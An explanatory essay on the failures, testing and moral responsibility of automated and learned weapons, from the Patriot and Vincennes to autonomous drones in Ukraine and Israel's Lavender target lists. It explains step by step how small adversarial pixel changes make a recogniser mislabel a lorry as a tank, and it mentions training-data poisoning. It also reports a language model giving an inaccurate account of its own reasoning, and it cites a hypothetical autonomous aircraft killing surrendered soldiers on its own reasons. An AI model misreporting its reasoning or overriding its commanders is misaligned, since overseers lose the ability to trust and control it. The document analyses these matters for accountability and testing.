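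Some weapons without computers have also followed rules that covered more than their intended targets. In 1943 the German navy introduced the T5, a torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. It could not distinguish the propellers of an Allied escort from those of the U-boat that had fired it. The navy foresaw this danger, so the torpedo ran straight for the first few hundred metres before homing, and crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after firing. Two U-boats that vanished in the winter of 1943–44 may still have been sunk by their own torpedoes, though nobody survived to confirm it. The Allies soon exploited the homing rule by towing noisemakers behind their ships.

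In December 1999 a Global Hawk, an American reconnaissance drone, landed safely at Edwards Air Force Base in California, then sped up while taxiing and ran off the paved surface, and its nose wheel collapsed. The aircraft's software had correctly followed a mission plan that set a taxi speed of 155 knots, about 287 kilometres an hour. Planning software had produced that figure, and the people who prepared the flight had not caught it. Nobody had chosen the speed, so even in a coded system a command can come from a calculation that no one has looked at.

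### When the machine was right

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had tracked the aircraft correctly, and its recordings showed the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But members of the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported a fighter descending towards them, and the captain gave the order to fire. The US Navy's investigation found that the equipment had worked as designed, and it blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. People still sometimes cite the incident as an early failure of automated weapons, because the ship carried Aegis.

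One later explanation gives more weight to the system's design. The computers had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to another aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate information about that aircraft instead of the airliner. If so, the fault lay in how the software and its users interacted, because the people in the control room were misled by a procedure that made sense to the engineers.

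The Vincennes crew fired because they misread accurate data, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 fired because they trusted a wrong classification. Telling crews to rely more on the computer might have saved the airliner, but it would not have saved the Tornado. Even someone who could predict exactly what Aegis would display could not have known from that what the crew would do. Hawley lists the Vincennes among several accidents that human-factors specialists had discussed widely by the 1990s, but he found no mention of any of them in the Patriot's own human-factors documents.

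### Drones that select their own targets

Both sides in the war in Ukraine use trained recognition software on a large scale, but usually only after a pilot has chosen the target. The software then keeps the drone locked on to the target during the last stretch of the flight. With full autonomy, the software also chooses the target.

The first people killed in a fully autonomous drone attack were probably Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024, though the story did not come out until June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a test in which ten quadcopters flew to the front line fully autonomously. Small Wars Journal reports that they were set to destroy everything they encountered. Nobody watched the attack through the drones' cameras. According to Tom's Hardware, people later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple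 of soldiers, one truck".

Nothing in this account went wrong from the operators' point of view. Kokhanovskyy said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The way to make that prediction come true is to give the recognition software very little to distinguish. If everything in an area counts as a target, the software cannot go wrong by confusing a lorry with a tank. It would also not spare a medic or a farmer, so the prediction is acceptable only if the commander knows who is there.

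Even that forecast is hard to check. Kokhanovskyy, the main source for the test, has a stake in the technology. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would involve people only at the last step, and he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Small Wars Journal qualifies its assessment with "if true". The public accounts omit how many of the ten drones hit nothing and whether anyone in the area survived.

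There is more physical evidence for the attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small Russian drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men near a petrol station. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station. Near the station, software was to select the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone hit a wall on the way in and exploded.

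Ukrainian investigators have several reasons to believe that no pilot was involved. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drone was one of a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals, and the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer from the fatal strike was not encrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain images it used to stay on course and the types of target it was meant to attack. *The New York Times* photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but its article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three.

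The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong, but it does not show that a learned system picked out three civilians and attacked them. As far as anyone has established, the drone failed to reach its target. The recogniser may have misidentified something as a tank and steered towards it, the navigation software may have made an error in avoiding the wall, or a gust or a mechanical fault may have pushed the drone off course. Only the first would be an error of recognition, and an ordinary guided weapon could have hit the same wall.

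The people who planned the attack also chose a petrol station in a city. Kramer reports that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres. If the drone had worked perfectly and blown up a propane tank, it might have killed the same people or more. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but they also selected a place where bystanders would be in danger whatever the drone's neural network had learned.

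The drone expert Vadym Kushnikov described the weapon to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". People gave it ordinary instructions by writing the route and choosing the categories of object to track, but what the software would accept as a propane tank depended on its training with simulated pictures. A real forecourt with shadows, parked cars and half-hidden tanks will differ from those pictures.

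Similar drones have been in use for longer. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a Russian model called the V2U. Ukrainian analysts found no remote-control components in the drones they recovered, and reported that V2Us picked targets independently and used painted markings to coordinate in groups. This is evidence of what the drones can do, but it gives little indication of how often they hit the wrong target.

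Supporters of autonomy can point to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which reports that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed. But reaching the target more often is an improvement only if the target is the right one. Some experts told Kramer that weapons should be required to carry AI, because an artillery shell cannot check what it is about to hit. This is a serious argument, and a fair test would compare the two weapons' errors against the same kinds of target. The same CSIS study says that target-recognition systems need constant updates with new battlefield data because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys, so a success rate measured before an update describes an earlier version of the system.

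### Lists of targets

Other learned systems recommend targets and leave the attack to people. At the end of 2023, several news outlets reported that Israel was using one called the Gospel in Gaza. *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), an article from the Lieber Institute, a centre on the law of war at the US military academy, reports that Israeli officials credited the system with raising the number of sites available for attack from 50 a year to more than 100 a day, which is more than 700 times as many. At 100 a day, one person working around the clock would have about 14 minutes to check each site.

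The best-known error rate concerns another system, Lavender, which marked people instead of sites. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army approved the list for wide use after checking several hundred names by hand and finding about 90% correct. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man.

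The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently to make sure an attack complied with international law. No outsider has been able to compare the two versions with the system's records.

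If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were mislabelled. Nobody has published how many people on the list the military attacked, so we can't tell from this how many died by mistake. The 10% also leaves out militants the system missed. It depends on what the checkers counted as correct, and they were probably using much the same intelligence as the software.

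The officers also explained some of the errors. Lavender rated people by how closely their behaviour resembled that of known militants, and police officers, civil defence workers and relatives of militants can have similar patterns of communication. One source said that the team had included civil defence workers among its training examples of militants, which would mean that some of the errors came from incorrect labels in the training data. Commanders could also lower the cut-off rating when they wanted more names on the list.

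On this account, nobody wrote a rule that marked any particular civil defence worker, and nobody could say in advance which names would be wrong. But the army had measured the error rate and could expect about one mistake in every ten names. A commander who accepted the list knowing that rate could hardly call the mistakes surprising.

American newspapers reported early in 2026 that US forces had also used a language model, Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's software in operations in Venezuela and Iran. The reports did not include the prompts, the model's answers or what officers did with them. Without those details, nobody can tell whether any bad decision began with the model, with outdated intelligence in the prompt, or with an officer who misread a sound answer. An investigator might also be unable to reproduce the model's answer, for the reasons that came up in the repeated-run experiments.

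Models can also affect weapons earlier, when the software is being written. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Russian developers had used AI to build software for attack drones. When a language model writes part of a weapon's code, the weapon can contain explicit rules that no person wrote. An engineer could still find the line responsible for a failure, as happened at Dhahran, but there might be nobody who remembered why it was there.

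### Missing counts and interested witnesses

The coded failures are much better understood than the learned ones. GAO's auditors read the Patriot's programs and machine instructions and confirmed the Army's explanation. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia also had the code, which showed what kinds of object the drone was supposed to attack. They would have to run the recogniser on many images to find out what it would have classified as a propane tank.

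Part of the difference comes from when the incidents were investigated and what was published, rather than from the technology. The Patriot and Vincennes investigations took place after the fighting or outside a major war, and governments published at least summaries. The attacks by learned systems are recent, and the first accounts of them appeared while the wars were still going on. If the Patriot's fault were known only from enemy officials who had examined captured parts, it might look just as mysterious. A government could remove some of the uncertainty about a learned system by publishing its tests and attack records, but its weights would still be hard to interpret.

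Even published inquiries reflect the interests of the people who run them. In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the Patriot's misidentification of the Tornado to a fault in the British aircraft's equipment. The British inquiry accepted that the equipment had failed but also criticised the criteria in the American computer. The allies agreed on most of the facts but stressed different causes, whereas the parties in Ukraine and Gaza disagree about the facts as well.

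Nobody can calculate a failure rate for most of these systems, either. For the Patriots of 2003, we can compare the two friendly aircraft they shot down with eleven engagements and 41,000 sorties. For the drones in Zaporizhzhia, we know of one fatal crash but have no public count of flights. The crash would suggest that these drones often fail to reach their targets if Russia had launched only twenty by then, but it would suggest very little if Russia had launched two thousand. Journalists also have more reason to report a drone that kills civilians than one that lands harmlessly in a field, and an army has more reason to announce a success than a failure.

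Data recorders would help investigators learn what a weapon did. Israeli crews discovered the Patriot's drift in 1991 because they had attached recorders to their systems. American commanders chose not to use recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down unexpectedly. One-way attack drones are harder to investigate, because the explosion usually destroys the drone's memory, and a drone without a radio link cannot send a copy first. Much of what investigators know about the Russian drones comes from those that failed to explode.

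## What testing before use can and cannot establish

Armed forces test weapons to try to find their faults before using them. Engineers can't tell how a learned recogniser will behave by inspecting its weights, so they run it on many cases, count the failures, and estimate how often it might fail in use.

### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose a tank recogniser mislabels a proportion p of the vehicles it processes. The engineers don't know p, so they test the recogniser on n images drawn at random from the kind it will process in use. If the tests are independent, meaning one result doesn't affect the next, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n.

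A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

| Clean tests | Failure rates ruled out with 95% confidence | Time needed at one test a minute |
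|---|---|---|
| 10 | above 26% | 10 minutes |
| 300 | above 1% | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% | 2 days |
| 30,000 | above 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 3 weeks |

The approximation is poor for ten tests, so the table uses the exact solution. A recogniser that passes 300 tests without a failure may have a failure rate far below 1%, or even zero. The tests show only that a rate above 1% would have made 300 passes unlikely. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the engineers then need about 470 tests instead of 300 to bring it down to 1%.

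Ruling out rare failures therefore takes many tests. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000. To show in advance that the rate was lower than that, the Army would have needed 60,000 test flights without a shootdown, more than the coalition flew in the war. When each test destroys the missile, testers may be able to run only ten.

The arithmetic also does not establish what failure rate is low enough. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that the first risk analyses, done for nuclear systems during the Cold War, set thresholds that people still use to judge safety-critical and defence systems, but that governments have not agreed on any for AI.

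### When the tests don't represent the war

A drone camera that records 30 frames a second produces 300 images in ten seconds. If the recogniser gets the first frame right, it will probably get the rest right too, because they show the same lorry in the same light. If engineers instead take 30 images from each of ten flights, and the results within a flight are always the same, they have ten independent tests and can rule out only failure rates above 26%. Running a deterministic recogniser 300 times on one image is even less informative, because every run gives the same answer.

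The mix of test images matters as much as their number. Suppose the recogniser fails on every lorry in a dusty field and on nothing else, and one test image in 1,000 shows such a lorry. The recogniser has a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests, and if it does, the engineers will correctly report a failure rate below 1%. Then a blocked road sends the lorries across dusty fields, where they make up a fifth of the vehicles the drone sees. The unchanged recogniser now fails 20% of the time.

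The engineers could test 300 images of lorries in dusty fields and 300 of every other combination of conditions. But they would have to think of dust first, and the number of combinations grows rapidly as conditions are added. For the weapon with ten subsystems in four states each, testing each of the 40 states 300 times would take 12,000 tests, while testing every combination 300 times would take about 315 million.

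Marks makes it a general condition on AI that the past resemble the future, and calls this "AI ergodicity". (The word has several other meanings in mathematics.) He requires that the process stay the same over time and that its history help to forecast the next event. A roulette wheel meets only the first requirement, because earlier spins don't help to predict the next one.

Testing requires less than Marks asks for. Engineers can measure a steady failure rate without knowing which image will fail, just as ten thousand spins of a roulette wheel give a good estimate of how often red comes up, although nobody can forecast a single spin. But the rate must stay steady. Marks thinks this is a reasonable assumption for self-driving cars, since motorways change little and nobody except terrorists is trying to make the cars crash. For weapons, he writes, "there are not a lot of wars available",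 so war games, field tests and simulations must take their place. He relies on military tacticians to imagine what else could happen, and accepts that they will miss things.

Updates cause a further problem, because a test result applies only to the weights that were tested. When Shaya added training images for most types of vehicle, recognition of the types left out got worse, so engineers can't assume that an improved recogniser will still pass its old tests. If they retrain it every two weeks, a three-week programme of 30,000 tests will never finish before the next update. Software can process stored images much faster than one a minute, but if the engineers keep adjusting the recogniser until it passes the same stored images, those images are no longer a random sample. Freezing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because performance can still decline when, for example, the enemy changes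 its camouflage. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists declining performance over time among the risks of military AI.

### An enemy who looks for the failure

Random testing measures how often a recogniser fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. If it fails on one image in a million, 30,000 random tests have only a 3% chance of revealing a failure. An enemy who finds such an image, and can make his lorries or tanks look like it, can cause the failure every time.

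An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly to cause a mistake. A simple image recogniser shows why such inputs exist. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the image a tank if the total is above 0. An image of a lorry scores −0.5. Somebody then changes each pixel's brightness by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the total, but together they raise it by about 1, so the recogniser labels the lorry a tank.

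An attacker can change every pixel by 0.01, which is too little for most people to notice. If the attacker brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the others, each of the 10,000 changes adds 0.0001 to the score. Together they raise the lorry's score by 1, from −0.5 to 0.5, so the system classifies it as a tank. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. A tester who tried random changes of 0.01 per pixel would practically never find the failure, because the score would have to move by 0.5, which is 50 times the typical movement.

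Small changes affect deep networks in much the same way as they affect simple sums. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which way to change each pixel, using the same method that training uses to change the weights. Keeping the weights secret helps, but Ukrainian investigators recovered an unencrypted computer from a Russian drone, and inputs that fool one network often fool others trained on similar images. In the field, an enemy can't change the camera's pixels directly and has to use paint, netting or decoys, which is harder. Marks mentions jewellery that fools facial recognition, and radar that fails when the enemy switches to a different type of decoy.

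Testers can search for such inputs themselves, and engineers can add what they find to the training data. But if a search finds nothing, that result gives no bound like 3/n on what a better search might find. Opponents can also interfere earlier, by planting harmful examples in the training data. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues list this tactic, called data poisoning, among the hazards of autonomous weapons in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

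### Kinds of predictability

A good test record makes a system predictable in one sense. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical predictability, or whether a system performs as well in use as it did in testing, from operational predictability, or how far people can anticipate its specific actions. Marks describes drones that explore an enemy building and return with a map. Such a drone might produce an accurate map 99 times out of 100, which would make it highly predictable in the technical sense. But nobody could say which corridor it would take first, because the building's layout would be unknown.

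Understandability is separate from predictability and depends on the person as well as the system. It helps people predict how a system will behave in conditions that were not tested. An engineer who knows that a recogniser relies on dust can foresee trouble in a dry summer, even if every test took place in wet weather. But people can fully understand a system they cannot predict, such as a roulette wheel, or predict a well-tested recogniser's error rate without understanding how it works. Holland Michel recommends standard measures for grading predictability, and research into how much predictability and understandability different uses require.

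Holland Michel's next report for UNIDIR (2021) dealt with failures that never appear in testing. He called them "known unknowns", since people can be sure that some will occur but can't say what they will be. In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, he gave the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports an area as almost empty of civilians. Soldiers acting on the drone's report may have no time to check it. The article adds that if testing had shown a camera mistaking trees for civilians, soldiers would know to watch for that. But if an infrared sensor mistook a cluster of radiators for people, and testing had never revealed the problem, they would have no reason to doubt the sensor until the shooting was over.

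When announcing the report, Holland Michel said that autonomous systems are unique in having failures that are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". The first Patriot failure is evidence against part of this claim, because it came from hand-written code and the Project Office could have foreseen it. The claim fits learned systems better, but "unforeseeable" is still too strong for a fault that a better choice of test images would have revealed.

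In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) use "the predictability problem" to mean the difficulty of predicting an AI system's outputs, whether correct or mistaken. They argue that even if developers made no mistakes, a system could produce "formally correct (but unwanted) outcomes" that nobody could foresee when it went into use. Such outcomes are determined in the causal sense, but not in the sense that someone intended them. Testing can miss them even when they occur, because a tester who compares each output with the specification will mark them as passes.

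Taddeo and colleagues recommend making the risk as low as reasonably practicable, as engineers do in other dangerous industries. They say users should accept less risk when a decision could do more harm. Blanchard and colleagues develop this idea for autonomous weapons. They observe that unpredictability is a matter of degree and that a machine's hardware and software limit what it can do, so a very unpredictable component might be acceptable if it could cause only negligible harm. For example, a drone with one small warhead and an hour of battery life can do limited damage, even if its recogniser fails. These limits are easier to establish in advance than the recogniser's failure rate, but they don't reduce that rate, and even a small warhead can destroy a lorry.

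### Proving what a network will do

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but engineers can sometimes prove things about one particular network. Suppose the inputs to the first tank recogniser, with score = 2 × barrel + 3 × dust − 2, can take any value between 0 and 1. If barrel is 0 and dust is at most 0.6, the score can't exceed 3 × 0.6 − 2 = −0.2, so the recogniser will never label the image a tank. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing can't do.

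Real networks are harder to check because their outputs are not simple weighted sums of their inputs. A common type of node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive (on) and 0 if it is not (off). If a checker knows which nodes are on, the whole network reduces to a sum like the one above, but 300 nodes have up to 2^300 combinations of on and off.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a method called Reluplex, which considers both states of a node only when it has to. They tried it on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The original design looked up the right manoeuvre in a table of more than two gigabytes. Researchers had trained 45 small networks of 300 nodes each to replace the table, using less than three megabytes in total. Each network takes the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores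 five options: carrying on, or turning weakly or strongly to the left or right.

They proved that one of the 45 networks always advises a strong right turn in a narrow set of situations where another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The other aircraft must be 250 to 400 feet away, between about 11 and 23 degrees to the left, and flying within a third of a degree of the exact opposite heading. The proof covers every combination of measurements in that region, including speeds within set ranges, and took more than five hours of computing. Proving that the same network advises no turn when the other aircraft is far away took about 50 hours. The method also found inputs for which one desired property failed, and ran out of time on some others.

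These proofs cover only the network's advice. Whether the aircraft avoid each other also depends on the sensors and on what the other pilot does. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors could make a network misclassify images on which it had passed a safety check.

Tools have become much faster since then. By 2025 the leading ones in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verification tools, could settle most of the ACAS Xu questions in seconds or minutes and handle some image networks with millions of weights. For images, though, they usually prove only that no change smaller than a certain size will alter the label of one picture. Such a proof would rule out an attack that changes every pixel by 0.01, but only for pictures the engineers already have. It doesn't show that the original label was right. ACAS Xu suits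 verification because people can write its specification in terms of distance and speed. No one can define "civilian lorry" in terms of pixels, and no tool in 2025 could prove anything comparable about a large language model's advice.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a network reaches its outputs. Their work could help testers choose their cases. For example, a tester who sees that a recogniser responds to dust will know to photograph lorries in dust. In Ribeiro's wolf experiment, a simple method of this kind showed most of the students that the classifier relied on snow.

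Researchers can only partially trace how a large model reaches an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study Anthropic published in March 2025, traced the steps by which one of its models produced particular answers. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. A model's account of its own reasoning can therefore be clear and plausible but wrong, which matters if an officer treats that account as the reason for an attack.

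By 2026 researchers could also change a model's behaviour by altering its internal patterns, but Drake and Eberstadt got mixed results, so each change still needs testing.

### How the Pentagon tests

The Department of Defense's main guidance on early testing of AI, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), treats testing as continuing as a system changes. It asks testers to look for emergent behaviour and to measure "calibrated trust", or whether users rely on a system as much as its performance justifies. Later, in operational testing, military users try the complete weapon in conditions meant to resemble combat. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees that stage and reports to Congress. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* says the office finished reviewing comments on a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems in the 2024 financial year.

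DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) assessed the testing of 26 systems, most of which are not mainly AI systems. It found the testing adequate for 16, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. Some programmes fell short for reasons that also undermine the 3/n bound. They collected too little data, tested a version that differed from the one troops would receive, or used ranges that couldn't reproduce realistic conditions. The office could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and rated four of them effective, or 36%, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. If the true rate were still 53%, a result that low would occur by chance about one time in five, so it isn't good evidence of a decline.

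The office says that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible", and it relies on simulation to fill the gaps. A simulator can run 30,000 trials overnight, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated world. The office therefore wants testers to keep checking simulations against physical tests, which is often difficult. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* reports that recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies. It also calls for a credible synthetic range for autonomous systems, and for more software and data experts to measure AI's performance and risk.

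The office had less capacity to do this in 2026 than two years earlier. In January 2025, Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for technologies such as AI. Four months later, the Secretary of Defense ordered staff cuts. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which cites GAO, the cuts reduced the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, and the number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173. Part of the fall in programmes came from merging entries on the list. GAO (2026) found that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight, and that a work stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

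GAO also reported that staff at the office worried the armed services could use a faster route for buying weapons to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. The office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on fast routes in February 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's director presents the reforms as a way to test earlier, combine tests that used to be separate and draw on data from a weapon's whole life. Data from use in the field could help with distribution shift, but the first troops to use the weapon would then be doing some of the testing.

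### Whether a measured record is enough

Testers may measure an opaque system thoroughly and still not know how it reaches its answers. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether a commander may rely on such a system.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers mostly need to know when a weapon will work, and only its designers and troubleshooters need to know why. Many autonomous weapons have no AI to explain. A missile that homes in on radar signals follows simple criteria, and a soldier who can predict what it will do in a given place can use it responsibly without being an engineer. Wood compares more complex systems to animals in combat roles. A handler can't fully explain what goes on in a dog's head but learns how the dog behaves. Wood also warns that explanations could do harm by making users think a system needs less watching.

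This means testing soldier and machine as a team, as Taddeo and colleagues also recommend. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, similarly wants armed forces to shift their attention from the reliability of models to how well people and machines think together. But teams take much longer to test than software. Nobody can run 30,000 exercises with real officers, so the bounds on a team's failure rate will be loose. The comparison with dogs is also limited, because a handler's experience of a dog stays useful for years, whereas an update can change a model overnight.

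Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, argues in *Targeting in the Black Box*, published by the Lieber Institute, that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, requires judgements that depend on reasons. An attacker must decide whether a person is a civilian and, if so, whether that person is taking a direct part in the fighting. The attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, which changes during the battle. A commander also has to verify the target, and Sullivan doubts that anyone can do this without knowing what information led the system to pick it. He accepts that in ordinary cases AI may distinguish soldiers from civilians more accurately than people do.

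William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, is less certain. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), he asks whether good test results are enough when a system might be "reaching those right answers for wrong reasons" and could later apply the same logic disastrously. He notes that people make mistakes too, but thinks others can usually identify a human error and learn from it. He expects governments to treat trust as a matter of degree and set a required level for each use. He suggests that a decision to use a nuclear weapon might need a ten out of ten. Tests can't establish that level of trust, because even n tests without a failure only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which never reaches zero.

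Wood and Sullivan disagree less than they appear to, because they have different tasks in mind. A commander who fires a radar-homing missile at an air-defence site already knows why the site is a lawful target and only needs the missile to hit it. Measured performance can be enough for that if the conditions match those of the tests. It is not enough when the system supplies the reason for the attack. If 90% of the names on a list like Lavender's are correct, that figure is the same for every name, including the civil defence worker's. To judge whether a particular person is a fighter, an officer needs the evidence about that person, such as the messages or movements that raised the rating. The system can show that evidence even if nobody understands its weights.

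Boothby also proposes that testers check whether a system reliably warns its operator when it isn't working as designed. He says they need a complete list of what can make the system go wrong, from hacking and corrupted software to bias and deception by the AI. Testers can check every cause on their list, but the list would probably not have included a cluster of radiators that looks like people.

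## Who is responsible for an output nobody foresaw

Even thorough testing can miss a fault. Suppose the tank recogniser has passed 3,000 tests without a mistake, which rules out failure rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence. None of the test images, however, showed a lorry in a dusty field. The army freezes the weights, and a commander sends the drone to find and attack tanks. An operator watches the video and has a few seconds to cancel each attack. When a blocked road forces a lorry across a dusty field, the recogniser marks it as a tank, the operator does not cancel the attack, and the drone kills six civilians. Nobody wanted these deaths, and the engineers did not know that the recogniser relied on dust.

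Several philosophers and lawyers argue that there may be no one responsible for the six deaths, because the error came from learning. This challenges the inference that someone must be responsible if machines only carry out what people put into them.

### The argument that people remain responsible

The United States (2020) told UN talks on autonomous weapons that machines are "not intervening moral agents", and that people do not escape responsibility for their decisions by using a weapon with autonomous functions. It also warned against describing weapons as if they were people. International humanitarian law imposes duties on states and individuals, so a "smart" weapon cannot break the law any more than a "dumb" one can.

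When a shop sells a kitchen knife and the buyer commits a murder with it, we blame the buyer and not the shop, because the buyer's free choice intervenes between the sale and the death. The recogniser makes no free choice, so a commander who sent it into battle cannot pass the blame on to it.

The delegation also described a missile that can recognise tanks. The US military classes it as semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank and fires at it, and as autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and find tanks for itself. The delegation asked states that called autonomous weapons inherently unpredictable whether they were objecting to the weapons or to an assumed way of using them. In the case of the lorry, both the weapon and its use matter. The fault was in the weights, but it killed people because a commander sent the drone to a place with dusty fields and civilian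 traffic.

Michael Schmitt, then head of the international law department at the US Naval War College, defended a similar view against campaigners who wanted to ban autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt 2013) begins with Seneca's line that a sword is only a tool in the killer's hands. Schmitt expects autonomous weapons to malfunction sometimes, as catapults did, but not to "go rogue". He argues that somebody has to decide how to program them, so the lack of human control over a particular attack does not mean that no human is responsible for it.

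Schmitt gives examples of people a court could convict, including a programmer who makes a weapon commit war crimes and an operator who, in an area where civilians and combatants are mixed, uses a weapon that cannot distinguish between them. Their commanders would also be guilty if they knew, or should have known, and did nothing. But all these people have, or ought to have, some knowledge that nobody had about the recogniser.

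*Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Conroy, 2024), prepared for a Red Cross conference, argues that some of the most shocking AI-enabled harms to civilians in current conflicts were "100% designed and enabled by humans". Kate Conroy, a philosopher who previously published as Kate Devitt, says people planned these attacks meticulously and the AI did exactly as they asked, so making AI more predictable would probably not have prevented them. She does not say this of every harm involving AI, and she accepts that learned systems can be very unreliable. But she blames people for that unreliability too, because they decide how to develop, test and limit the machines.

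That last claim applies to the lorry, since people took the photographs and chose the tests. People therefore caused the fault, but it does not follow that anyone was to blame for it. The American argument has the same limit. If no moral agent intervened between the commander and the deaths, the machine is not to blame, but that does not mean the commander is. No moral agent intervenes in a landslide, for example, and often nobody is to blame for it.

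### The argument that learning leaves a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do in the light of them.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine specifies what the machine will do and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator is then responsible for what the machine does within that specification, and the manufacturer for any departure from it.
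3. What a learning machine does depends partly on what it has learned, which nobody can fully inspect or predict.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control.
5. It would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for those actions.

A candle illustrates the second step. If someone uses a working candle to burn down a house, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. To illustrate the rest, Matthias imagines a robot dog that tries different ways of walking and finds that galloping saves its battery. It then gallops into a small child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents who switched it on had no reason to expect that it would.

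Matthias thinks people will not give up learning machines, because fixed programs cannot do many of the jobs people want done. Society must therefore either change its rules or accept the gap. He also says the philosophical debate about determinism makes no difference to his argument. He is right, because its first step concerns only what people know and can choose.

The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use, like the robot dog. Their designers have to let them make mistakes, because that is how they learn. But the recogniser's weights were frozen, so the engineers could test exactly the system that would fly, and they could have found the unforeseen output if they had had the right photograph.

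Sparrow starts from a different kind of case. An autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no mistake about who they are, and it has reasons of its own, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow then argues as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone fairly responsible for the deaths the weapon causes.
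2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, or if it has learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions without determining them.
4. The machine is not responsible, because punishment requires suffering and the machine cannot suffer in a way that would move us.
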